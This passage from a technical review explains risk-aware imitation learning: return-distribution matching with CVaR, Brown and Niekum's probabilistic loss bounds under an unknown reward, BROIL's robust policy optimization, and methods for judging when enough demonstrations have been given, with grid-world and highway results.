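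A two-step task illustrates the second limit. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and always leads to the same state. In that state, the expert can take a sure 0.5 or gamble on an even chance of 0 or 1. The expert gambles only after winning the first step, so its total is never below 0.5. A policy without memory can only copy how often the expert gambles, which is half the time. Its mean return is 1, the same as the expert's, but its total is 0 in one episode out of eight.

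Lazzati and Metelli therefore give the policy the reward collected so far as an additional input. In their simplest algorithm, a form of behavior cloning, the policy chooses each action as often as the expert did in the same state with the same running total. The aim is a small Wasserstein distance between the policy's and the expert's return distributions, which is roughly how far the policy's returns would have to shift to match the expert's. If this distance is at most ε, the CVaR values differ by at most ε/α. For the worst 1% of episodes (α = 0.01), ε has to be 100 times smaller than the acceptable error in the CVaR.

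The guarantees cover tasks with a finite number of states, and most of the analysis assumes a known reward. The tests are numerical simulations of such tasks, so it is still unclear how well the approach works on robots like the hopper.

### Bounds when the reward is unknown

Trial counts and CVaR both require someone to recognize a bad outcome. An imitation learner may not know which outcomes the expert considers bad. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much worse than optimal a policy could be, given this uncertainty:

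1. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, scaled so that the sizes of the weights add up to 1.
2. Draw many possible rewards, favoring those that explain the demonstrations. The expert takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(c · Q(s, a)), where Q is the best total reward available after that action and c expresses how reliable the expert is.
3. For each sampled reward, compute the policy's loss, which is the best possible return minus the policy's return.
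4. Sort the losses and take a high percentile, such as the 95th, as the bound.

Because the number of samples is finite, Brown and Niekum choose a loss slightly higher in the sorted list, so that it is at least the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence. The reasoning is the same as for clean tests. With 59 samples, for example, the largest loss is enough, because the chance that all 59 fall below the 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. These samples require computation but no robot trials.

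The bounds were tested on 200 random 9 × 9 grid worlds with eight types of terrain. The policies came from a version of Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning, and the bounds were compared with an older one by Syed and Schapire.

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | How often it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Niekum, 95th percentile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
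| Brown and Niekum, 99th percentile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 | 100% |

With these rewards and a discount of 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10, so the older bound is uninformative at these sample sizes. It would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, the value the new bound gives after one.

The conditions favored the new bound because Brown and Niekum drew the true rewards at random in the way the method assumes, and the demonstrations were optimal. When the demonstrator instead took a random action 20% of the time, the result depended on c, which sets how much weight the method gives the demonstrations. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that nearly always held and were tighter than a simple worst-case bound. At c = 50, the method gave the demonstrations too much weight and often underestimated the loss. A user has to choose c without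 knowing how reliable the demonstrator is.

An experiment on a simulated highway shows why safety bounds should account for which rewards are likely. Brown and Niekum ranked three policies using one demonstration of collision-free driving. The first policy avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the second stayed on the road but ignored other cars, and the third tried to hit them. Brown and Niekum's bounds of 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44 ranked the policies correctly. The worst-case bound, which considers only how far a policy's average features are from the demonstration's, gave 5.51, 1.93 and 4.11. It ranked the only safe policy last because that policy's choice of lanes differed most from the demonstrator's.

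### Acting cautiously under an unknown reward

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the sampled rewards to choose a policy instead of judging one. Their method, BROIL, solves

maximize λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[ψ(π, R)],

where ψ is the policy's return under the sampled reward R, or its advantage over the demonstrator under that reward. CVaR here covers the worst rewards among the samples, not the worst episodes. RAIL guards against bad luck during an episode, while BROIL guards against having misunderstood the expert. At λ = 1 the policy ignores this risk, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases.

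In one of two small case studies, a demonstration crosses white cells and avoids red ones, but does not show how bad red is. The policy for λ = 1 takes a shortcut through red cells. The policy for λ = 0 avoids red cells altogether when ψ is the advantage over the demonstrator, but crosses one when ψ is the plain return, because white cells may also be bad and the detour is long. The mathematically cautious setting, λ = 0, can therefore still send a robot through a suspected hazard.

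BROIL had a higher expected return and a better CVaR than two earlier methods, one that ignores risk and one that optimizes for the worst possible reward. Brown and colleagues measured this over the same sampled rewards that BROIL had optimized over, which gives BROIL an advantage. They did not count how often a bound held in the case studies, and they state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

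*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses Brown and Niekum's bound to choose which demonstrations to request. BROIL originally required a known model with a finite number of states, but *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends it to continuous states and unknown dynamics.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the bound to decide when a robot has enough demonstrations. They divide the policy's loss by that of a random policy, so a user can set a limit of, say, 5% without knowing the scale of the reward. The robot requests demonstrations until the bound falls below this limit. On 5 × 5 grids with four features, the bound was correct in almost every case and came close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

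These bounds cover only uncertainty about the reward. Like apprenticeship learning, they don't cover hazards that have no feature of their own. They also don't account for errors in the model of the robot's motion, so a robot that satisfies them still needs test runs.
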